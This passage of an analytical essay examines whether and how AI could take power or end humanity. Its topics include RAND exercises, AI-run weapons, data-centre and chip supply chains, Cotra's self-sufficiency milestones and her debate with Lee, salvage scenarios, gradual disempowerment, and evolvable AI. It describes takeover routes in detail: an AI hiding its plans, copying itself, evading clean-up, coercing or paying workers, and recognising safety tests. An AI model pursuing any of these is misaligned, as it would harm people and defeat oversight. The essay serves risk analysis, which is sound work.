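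Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to quickly deter Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the cooperation they needed a week later. An AI might therefore avoid having to fight an alliance by preventing one from forming.

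Participants also judged the government's ability to shut down robots, vehicles and infrastructure to be poor. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible. These machines belong to many different companies, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far.

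The last judgment depends heavily on the scenario, which assumes that the agents have already spread around the world and can run factories. Two hours of discussion also can't show how an army or a power company would perform in a real emergency. The exercises are better evidence about preparation. Participants said that the United States had neither a plan for responding to such an attack nor the means to carry out a plan, and officials are in a good position to know this.

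Rival AI systems might help to defend people. Karnofsky agrees that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening scenarios, but thinks it fails if the AI systems have more in common with one another than with us. He considers this fairly likely if developers train them in similar ways. But systems that are very determined to achieve their goals might come into conflict over quite small differences in those goals, and early competition between them could give people time to react. A war between powerful AI systems could still go very badly for everyone else, and even people who benefited from it might have no say in how it ended.

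### Power without much intelligence

Karnofsky assumes AI systems as able as skilled people, but Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who works on robotics, argues in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) that the existential threat is "super-power" rather than "super-intelligence". He writes that an AI well below human intelligence could pose this threat if it were put in charge of something like nuclear weapons.

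In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The software had no goals and nothing anyone would call intelligence, but it might have started a nuclear war if it had been able to order a launch itself.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) apply similar reasoning to current AI. They warn that it could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The AI then wouldn't need to control any weapons, because people would make the fatal decision themselves.

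An AI system with modest intelligence could cause a disaster, for example by firing missiles on a false alarm, but it probably couldn't defeat organised resistance. It couldn't negotiate, repair its losses or plan for what the survivors would do next. RAND's findings also suggest that some people would survive even the worst nuclear war. Kuipers's argument is therefore stronger as a warning about catastrophe than as an account of how AI could take permanent control, which needs more support.

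Anyone assessing the danger should look at which machines an AI model can control. Tests of a model's intelligence are a poor measure of the risk if somebody has connected a mediocre model to a dangerous machine. People can also decide not to make that connection.

### How much power people had handed over by late 2026

Some machines have been able to use force on their own for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without a person pulling the trigger. It has a narrow purpose and a short range, but governments are now planning to use autonomous machines much more widely.

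On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). He promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" towards autonomous and robotic forces, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026).

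The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach an initial level of operation by 1 October 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. A four-star officer would lead it, so a human would remain in command while machines did more of the fighting. Bringing the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters might make the drones easier to secure, but it could also give an intruder a single target if the drones came to share software.

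AI is also moving into nuclear systems, mostly in roles that inform decisions. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that US early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how they process, check and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that safeguards for AI in nuclear systems are not in place, and calls for new safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

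Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons would be a far bigger step. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. That agreement helps, but it wouldn't prevent the problem that worries Slovic and Lin, in which a person makes that decision using bad information from a machine.

Civilian machines are harder to count. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and networked computers help run water and power systems. Most of these computers don't contain an advanced AI model, but a capable AI might be able to break into them. Participants in RAND's exercises wanted to know which such systems were in use across the United States and which they could safely switch off.

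By late 2026, people had given AI enough access to make a serious accident or attack possible, but nothing close to the forces it would need to defeat a major army. That could change quickly, because governments and companies are paying for robots and vehicles that AI can operate. Some participants in RAND's exercises suggested building physical shutdown switches into these machines, since a software-only switch might not work once an intruder controls the software.

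## Running without human labour

An AI that had overpowered everyone would still need people to maintain its equipment, such as its cooling pumps. Of the proposed sequences, only RAND's strictly requires an AI to keep running without people. Experts on factories, power stations and supply chains can contribute more on this step than on any other, because it mostly concerns existing machines.

### What keeps one data centre running

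Data centres need electricity, which depends on people to run the power stations, match supply to demand and repair the lines after storms. If the grid fails, batteries usually take over for a few minutes and diesel generators for a day or two, and then somebody has to deliver more fuel. In *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 owners and operators for the Uptime Institute, which studies the industry, and found that power problems are still the most common cause of significant outages.

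Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so a data centre full of AI chips can overheat within minutes of losing its cooling. For every unit of electricity that reaches its computers, the average data centre in the survey uses another 0.52 units, mainly for cooling. Technicians replace the pumps, fans and chillers when they wear out.

The computers need attention too. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The average node (a computer holding one or more of these chips) was available 99.5% of the time, so it was out of action for about seven minutes a day. In one case, a fault in a single chip put a node out of service for 23 hours. In another case, a memory error continued for 17 days because nobody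 was monitoring the chip closely enough to reset it.

Software could handle many of these restarts, but operators are cautious about giving AI control. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* found that most would let AI analyse sensor data and predict which parts will need maintenance, but would not let it control equipment or change configurations. They may become less cautious, since more than half of the operators in the 2026 survey had trouble finding qualified staff.

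### How long the chips last

Chips also wear out, after about five to seven years according to AI Impacts, and an AI would then need new ones from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world.

Newer figures suggest that the chips last longer than that. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, an investment newsletter, Zeoli (2026) notes that Google retired one model from its cloud nine years after its launch and Microsoft retired another after eight, although the chips still worked. Some of the individual chips may have been younger. On the Illinois system, staff physically replaced 0.36% of one type of chip per year and 0.82% of a newer type. These rates are rough because they come from only six replacements, and the newer chips had been running for less than five months. Zeoli traces a popular claim that chips last only one to three years to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed engineer.

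Chips malfunction far more often than they fail permanently. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. But most memory errors need only a software repair and a restart.

Companies also have reasons to replace chips that still work. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still works, because rivals with newer chips can do the same work more cheaply. An AI with no rivals could keep its old chips until they failed.

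So the estimate of five to seven years is probably too low for an AI that only wanted to survive. This does not change the argument much, because the chips would be among the last things to fail, and an AI that had lost its power supply could not use chips that still worked.

Replacing the chips would be the hardest part. Factories print the finest patterns on them with extreme ultraviolet machines, which take over a year to obtain. Silicon wafers can take six months and a new grid connection several years, according to Dai and Swaminathan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Operations*. Making the wafers also requires quartz mines, refineries and transport between them. AI Impacts adds that each step depends on a few organisations in different parts of the world, and that much of the knowledge required exists only in engineers' heads. Other organisations have found this knowledge hard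 to copy.

### What self-sufficient AI means

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems and the chips, robots, factories and power supply behind them, which together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra proposed this as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways.

Under this definition, being able to do the work without people isn't enough. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people were still running all the power stations when they died, the AI might not be able to build the robots in time. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she doesn't expect a long gap between AI being able to do the work and actually doing it. She thinks AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work, and doubts that regulation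 or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

In April 2026 she added a way to measure progress towards that point. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks what would happen to an industry's output if all the people in it stopped working. Let $Y$ be the output with both people and AI, $Y_{AI}$ the output with AI and other machines alone, and $Y_H$ the output with people but no AI. Her three thresholds are then:

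| Threshold | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | $Y_{AI} > 0$ | The machines can just barely produce something by themselves |
| Parity | $Y_{AI} > Y_H$ | Losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | $Y_{AI} > Y$ | Output would rise if the people left |

Farming hasn't reached even the first step. Without machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would stop entirely, because tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. Chess is past the third step, since a human partner only slows a chess computer down.

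Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. That gives six milestones. She thought AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, and wouldn't have been shocked to learn that it already had. She guessed that parity would take another couple of years and supremacy one more. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from much less data, so automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

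Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficiency but not quite the same, because things wear out. If factories make $m$ chips a year and a fraction $d$ of all chips fails each year, the number of working chips settles at

$$N = \frac{m}{d}$$

If 10% of chips fail each year, a factory making 100,000 chips a year can sustain a million of them, and one making 1,000 can sustain 10,000. An AI population could therefore survive with an industry far smaller than today's, though the population would shrink first. But the AIs would still need to make some of everything essential. If they could produce every part of a chip factory except the vacuum pumps, the factory would eventually stop working because they couldn't replace pumps that failed.

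### The debate between Cotra and Lee

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about how soon self-sufficient AI might arrive. Cotra gives it a better than even chance of arriving within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

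Cotra and Lee disagree about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra suspects that their hardware is better than their software, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing.

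Lee worries even more about repairs. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth having, however well it works on the other days. His example is Starship's delivery robots, which seemed to work very well when he saw them on a university campus six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Dai and Swaminathan report more than eight million Starship deliveries at over 150 locations, which is a substantial business but has hardly changed how people get lunch.

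He also expects most automation to stop just short of replacing people. A robot fixed to a factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do 90% or more of a job if somebody brings it the parts. The remaining tasks are spread around the world, so if an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do what the machines can't. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will take over these tasks together, much as language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time.

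Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, or that AI will be good enough at learning by trial and error to recover it. Lee doubts that automating a chip factory would be so profitable, since machines probably do most of the routine work there already.

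Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such technology could take decades to develop. This part of her forecast is the hardest to test because there is no trend to extrapolate.

They agree much more about what would change their minds:

- Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make.
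- Cotra would track improvements in robot hands, and ask whether good hands are impossible to make or merely unprofitable.
- Lee would look particularly at cost and ease of repair. Large numbers of cheap, reliable robots would count against him even if their hands were poor.
- Cotra would expect machines to take over more and more of the work in chip factories and power stations. If they didn't, or if general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would move her forecast for the robot route later.
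- Lee would take rapid progress in robotics without many humanoids as a sign that people will remain essential.

Lee's examples are good evidence of how fast robots spread when ordinary companies develop them for ordinary customers. Cotra assumes in her forecast that much more capable AI will do the engineering, and if so, Lee's examples would be a poor guide. So they disagree partly about robots and partly about how much AI research will speed up.

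### How many robots there are

According to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
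| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid robot production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière don't take this projection very seriously, because production is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. By Lee's test, the fast rise in production doesn't yet show that the robots are useful.

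They also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest components are precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand rose sharply at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

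Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. At 3 million a year, building 10 million humanoid robots would take a little over three years. But if each robot lasted only two years, that rate could never sustain a fleet of more than 6 million. Her ten-year forecast therefore looks physically possible if useful robots arrive soon and last long enough.

At first, people would also have to build and staff the robot factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take around 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. Their forecast mostly leaves out robots that build robots, since these would matter only after the first few waves of production.

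Unstaffed factories exist. The Japanese company Fanuc has let robots make other robots unattended for weeks at a time. But such a factory still depends on people elsewhere for parts, power and repairs.

### Why automation spreads unevenly

Researchers in operations, the study of how organisations produce and deliver things, have looked closely at why automation works in some places and not others. They write about business, so any conclusions here about AI takeover are not theirs.

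Dai and Swaminathan describe a "jagged and uneven implementation frontier". Machines can now spot defects on silicon wafers that are too small for people to see, and some studies suggest that predicting which equipment will fail can cut breakdowns by up to half. But fitting sensors to old production lines is expensive, and the gains often take a long time to arrive. One bad prediction can stop a whole line, and one visible mistake can put workers off using the system. Sixty-five percent of US hospitals already use AI, but rural hospitals lag behind.

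Uneven automation across industries matters because an AI without people would need its whole supply chain to run without them. If 95 of the 100 industries it relied on were fully automated, a lack of workers in the other five could still stop it. Average levels of automation therefore make an AI look closer to self-sufficiency than it is.

Yossi Sheffi, an engineering professor at MIT, reports in *Technology is not enough* (2024) that in 2018 the head of the Chinese retailer JD.com hoped automation would cut its 160,000 jobs to fewer than 80,000 within ten years. By 2020 the company had 310,000 employees, and it employed more people for each dollar of revenue than before. The ten years aren't over yet, but after two the company was much further from its goal than when it started.

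He mainly argues that automation works best when conditions are stable, and that people keep things going when they aren't. In 2017 a cyberattack shut down the computers that ran Maersk's shipping operations at 76 ports and on 800 vessels. Staff at the affected companies found old plans and did what they could by hand. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, General Motors first thought it might run short of 390 parts, then found the number was 5,830, because its other suppliers had Japanese suppliers of their own. A team of experienced staff tracked down spare stock and alternative parts, and the company avoided almost all the shutdowns it had feared.

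The death of every human would cause far more disruption than either of these. An AI would face something like General Motors' problem in every industry at once, without the people who solved it.

How hard it would be for an AI to run without human labour depends on the AI. Sheffi was writing in early 2024 about systems that follow fixed rules or learn from past data, and his example of a robot that can't make sense of "help with the stupid generator" is now out of date. A current language model would probably understand the request and could do much of the work of tracking down 5,830 missing parts, but repairing the generator would still be harder.

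### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

AI Impacts uses these dependencies to argue against one particular picture of extinction, in which an AI kills everybody without warning in a world much like ours. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI needs electricity, spare parts and new chips.
2. People currently do essential work at many points in supplying them.
3. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them.
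4. It couldn't be confident of replacing those people without first testing that it could.
5. So killing everyone without such tests would risk destroying itself.

AI Impacts calls this "murder-suicide". The second premise is clearly true today. The fourth is more debatable because it depends on how much a very capable AI could work out from textbooks, sensors and simulations, but Lee's point about chip factories supports it. Most people have good hands but can't run a chip factory, and robots with perfect hands wouldn't automatically have the skills either.

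One reply is that the AI could wait, either by testing its skills first or by letting companies automate their own supply chains and acting once it no longer needed anybody. AI Impacts answers that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. That answer works only if the AI does these things in secret, because they wouldn't look suspicious if companies had asked for them.

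The AI could also keep people working for it through payment, threats or persuasion. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need the cooperation of many people with particular skills in many countries, and couldn't just pick the most gullible. But these people already do the work for wages, and most of them don't know which AI systems their power station supplies, so an AI that paid the bills might not need to persuade them.

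A third reply disputes the premise about survival. Some AI systems might not care what happened after they achieved their goal, just as people sometimes kill others and then themselves. AI Impacts accepts this possibility but points out that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone. That is fair, but it doesn't cover an AI that a person instructed to cause extinction, or one whose goal was extinction itself.

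A reader objected that AI Impacts had listed the problems an AI would face without trying hard to solve them from the AI's point of view, and so had missed some obvious partial solutions, such as salvage.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

In a discussion under a post by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, one participant proposed a scenario in which an AI starts with very little hardware. Everyone on Earth has suddenly died, but an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new chip runs another copy of the AI. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it. The AI would take a long time to rebuild chip manufacturing, but with no humans left, it would be under no time pressure.

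Another participant objected that the power stations would fail within weeks, then realised that the solar panel made them unnecessary. He conceded that such an AI could rebuild its supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

AI systems running without human labour would need electricity, which they might get from rooftop solar panels and electric car batteries, since roofs and cars are plentiful. A large data-centre chip draws up to 700 watts. A typical 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so each chip would need about ten panels. Today's best models need many chips. A server with eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts, which would take about 140 panels, or the roofs of seven houses, plus the batteries of two or three electric cars to get through a night.

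The robots are more of a problem. Suppose each breaks down at random, on average $f$ times a day, and that the one still working can complete $r$ repairs a day. The average time until both are broken at once is

$$T = \frac{3f + r}{2f^2}$$

If each robot breaks down once a week and a repair takes a day, both will be out of action after about 35 days on average. If each breaks down once in 100 days, they will last about 14 years. The example therefore depends heavily on Lee's question of how often robots need repair. Starting with more robots helps too. Five that each broke down weekly would last about 13 months, even if they could repair only one at a time, and they could use that time to build a sixth.

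A single chip would also be fragile. Judging by the Illinois data, it would probably run for years, but sooner or later it would crash and need a restart. The robots couldn't restart it, because it would be their only controller. An automatic restart switch would deal with many crashes, and a second chip with its own copy of the AI would deal with most of the rest. The first few weeks would therefore be the most dangerous.

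After that, the AI would have decades to learn how to make chips. If it salvaged 10 million chips and 10% failed each year, it would still have more than 400,000 after 30 years, and it could make the supply last longer by keeping some in storage. The participant who proposed the example also thinks a minimal chip industry could be much simpler than ours, because it wouldn't have to make chips cheaply. Machines that draw patterns with electron beams are far too slow for commercial mass production, but an AI could use millions of them. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals and vacuum equipment, and nobody has shown how small an industry making all of these could be.

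The cheap robots are more plausible than they sound. Students have built robots for about $20,000 that can cook a meal by remote control, which supports Cotra's view that minds are a bigger obstacle than bodies. However, cooking a meal is much easier than rebuilding a gearbox.

The example's biggest assumption is that an AI could run on a few salvaged chips and teach itself to rebuild an industry. As far as anyone knows, no existing system could do this. The example also starts after everyone is dead. A few thousand survivors with hammers could do a lot of damage to solar panels, and RAND's team expected survivors in most of its scenarios.

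Salvage weakens the supply-chain argument but doesn't defeat it. A sufficiently capable AI wouldn't need to automate the whole economy before killing everyone, as long as it had some robots, a local power supply and confidence that it could manage the rest. Its future would depend on skills it had never tested, as AI Impacts says, but its chances might be better than AI Impacts suggests.

### Whether an AI would need to be self-sufficient

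People could lose control of an AI that still depended on them. Rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers without having to obey them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while people still did key physical work. Lee can also imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. He doubts that people would accept this, but thinks it would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace them.

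An AI's dependence on human labour gives people some power over it, since they could refuse to supply fuel or replace broken parts. To use that power, they would have to know that they had lost control, agree on what to do and accept the consequences. An AI that needed a few thousand people might be able to guard or bribe them, but one that needed tens of millions would find it hard to stop them all from refusing. This is why Cotra wants somebody to work out how many people AI relies on now and to track the number over time.

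Keeping control permanently is harder, because the AI would have to prevent a successful revolt for as long as it needed people. Self-sufficiency would remove that risk. An AI that still depended on human labour would need a way to keep people working, though they could work willingly if they had come to rely on the system themselves.

Cotra says that self-sufficiency "seems like a requirement" for extinction, because an AI that killed everyone without it would also destroy itself. But this means an AI would need self-sufficiency to survive human extinction, not to cause it. In RAND's climate scenario, for example, the AI wouldn't have to survive. An AI that had to hunt down survivors would need to keep running, perhaps for several years, but that would require much less than the ability to multiply indefinitely.

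## Whether AI could gain power without passing through these steps

Most of the proposed sequences list what an AI would need to win a conflict with people who are trying to stop it. Some researchers object that this is only one kind of disaster. People might give their power away gradually, many smaller harms might together bring down the institutions they rely on, or AI systems might evolve to resist control without anyone planning it. If any of these could happen, blocking the listed steps would not remove all of the risk.

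### Handing over power because it pays

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many voluntary transfers of work and decisions to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could happen without any sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI seeking power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
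2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because nothing works without human labour and thought.
3. Firms and governments that replace people with better or cheaper AI will outcompete those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them.
5. Power lost in one area makes it harder to keep power in the others, since rich companies can influence both laws and public opinion.
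6. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens.

The paper's most original claim is that institutions serve people because they need them. For more than a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to workers, who spend most of it on things they want. Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Revenue from AI might have a similar effect everywhere.

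In the milder version of this future, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

This route replaces most of the steps with something less dramatic:

| Step | In a seizure of power | In gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | The AI outwits its opponents | AI does most jobs better or more cheaply than people |
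| Contrary goals | The AI wants something its operators would reject | Not needed, since each system can do what its owner asks |
| Deceiving people | The AI hides its plans | Not needed |
| Escape from correction | The AI hides, copies itself or resists shutdown | People could switch the systems off, but would lose too much |
| Physical power | The AI seizes or builds weapons | Governments and companies put AI in charge of machines |
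| Running without human labour | Needed in order to outlive humanity | Happens bit by bit, and weakens people's bargaining power |

Gradual disempowerment therefore depends more on AI replacing human labour than most of the sequences do, but it doesn't require AI to be fully self-sufficient. If a government needed only 5% of its citizens to keep everything running, the other 95% would already have lost most of their leverage.

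*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, considers the objection that such corporations would speed up this process. It answers that governments could tax AI and redistribute the money, and that people could still vote and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny this, but they think it moves the problem. A government that paid everyone an income from taxes on AI would solve poverty, but its citizens would depend on it while it no longer depended on them. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* calls this kind of answer a shell game. Economists expect the state to step in, and others expect culture to restrain the state. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but AI reduces the need for people in all these areas at once.

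People with trustworthy AI advisers could also ask them how to avoid losing their influence, which might help a lot. But if the advice were to completely reform the government, somebody would still have to do it despite opposition from those who benefit from the current system.

### Instrumental succession

In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) applies a similar idea to AI companies. According to the standard theory of power-seeking, an AI with a fixed goal will protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. Estep points out that today's language models have no fixed goal of their own, because they work on whatever their users ask for. But their developers already do this for them by guarding them against theft and unauthorised changes, working on making them more capable, and buying them chips and electricity. As developers delegate more of this work to the AI, it ends up protecting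 itself, improving itself and acquiring resources without having decided to.

Estep compares this to a car in which an automatic system learns by watching a human driver. The system takes over a little more of the driving each year, until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

The main evidence is from Anthropic, where Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of new code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that the figure for September was above 90%. The company's engineers now mostly direct and review the work.

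These numbers show that people have handed a great deal of work to AI, but they may still control what gets built. That depends more on whether reviewers understand what they approve and could refuse it, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure. Estep plausibly expects careful review to become difficult once the AI's work is beyond its reviewers' understanding, but nobody has shown when that will happen.

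Estep is also much less worried about the outcome than Kulveit and colleagues. They want to limit AI's influence through taxes and mandatory human oversight, while Estep warns against unnecessary barriers to AI's growth and suggests that people should merge with it. Someone could accept Estep's account of how power moves and still find this response strange.

### Many smaller harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is caused by one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over. An accumulative one happens when smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something triggers an irreversible collapse.

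Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could survive any one of these problems by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people trust one another too little to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

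A criminal gang or a government could have launched the attack in this story, so no AI has to want anything, hide anything or escape from anyone. A long enough blackout would even shut the AI systems down. The result could be an existential catastrophe without any uncontrollable AI, so the story falls outside most of the sequences. But it fits Barrett and colleagues' account of accidents, in which controls decay until one event exposes several weaknesses.

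One objection to the accumulative route is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilisations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered within a few years, so COVID-19 is better evidence that a crisis can spread than that it can be permanent. RAND's point that people are numerous, scattered and adaptable also counts against permanent collapse. The accumulative route is a more convincing account of how AI could contribute to a terrible catastrophe than of how it could end humanity's future.

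The two kinds of risk also need different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI for the decisive kind, similar to the control of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative kind, many separate bodies would each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment together as "gradual loss of control". Both start slowly, but their outcomes differ. Institutions break down in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may work extremely well but no longer serve people.

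### Copies that evolve

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals vary, that they pass on their differences, and that some of those differences lead to more copies. The individuals don't have to plan or even be intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, changes the behaviour of mammals without having a brain.

In an April 2026 *PNAS* paper, *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warned that AI systems may soon meet these conditions. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems copy themselves without anyone choosing which ones.

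Their main worry is that imperfect control would favour the AIs that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an AI are spreading across the internet, and one has a change that hides it from clean-up software. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies, and the survivors then multiply until there are a million again. Without any copy deciding to resist, the hidden kind grows to about 1 in 10,000 copies after the first clean-up, 1 in 100 after the second, half after the third and 99% after the fourth.

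They add that selecting AI for intelligence might well make it harder to control, whereas breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at getting out of the field.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and his colleague Simon Friederich had already argued against this kind of worry in *The Selfish Machine*. They compare today's AI to domesticated animals, because developers, customers and regulators all favour systems that are helpful and obedient. They agree that AI competing and reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

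In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies this to the new paper's examples. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly modifies coding agents and keeps the promising ones. Müller and colleagues see it as a move towards an ecosystem, but Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests used to select the agents. He also points out that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for skill without making them harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent can open accounts and run code.

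*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that even breeders can go wrong. As systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, so they could miss a rare but catastrophic fault. There is also evidence that models can recognise tests, so a developer who keeps whichever model does best on safety tests might end up keeping one that is good at spotting them. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* responds that dog breeders also judged animals by what they could see, for thousands of years, and it went well. That comparison is weaker if models can recognise tests, because dogs didn't know when a breeder was assessing them.

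The two sides disagree most about how close the danger is:

- Steels thinks AI development will inevitably draw on the power of evolution, "and probably soon", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so by breaking into other machines. They say that this isn't evolution yet but could lead to it. They give no date, and think that anyone who does should be cautious.
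- Boudry calls their assessment "overstated". He thinks selfish drives would take at least thousands of generations of unsupervised selection to develop, and that this hasn't begun. He does expect some AI to end up reproducing in the wild eventually, by accident or because somebody releases it. Even then, he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

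Both sides support the most practical measure, a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest assessing how far a system has acquired the ingredients of evolution. This would show regulators when to step in and give the two sides something to measure.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment on how quickly selection can work. The researchers gave 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each earned money for submitting an answer, right or wrong, and paid for every token it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's.

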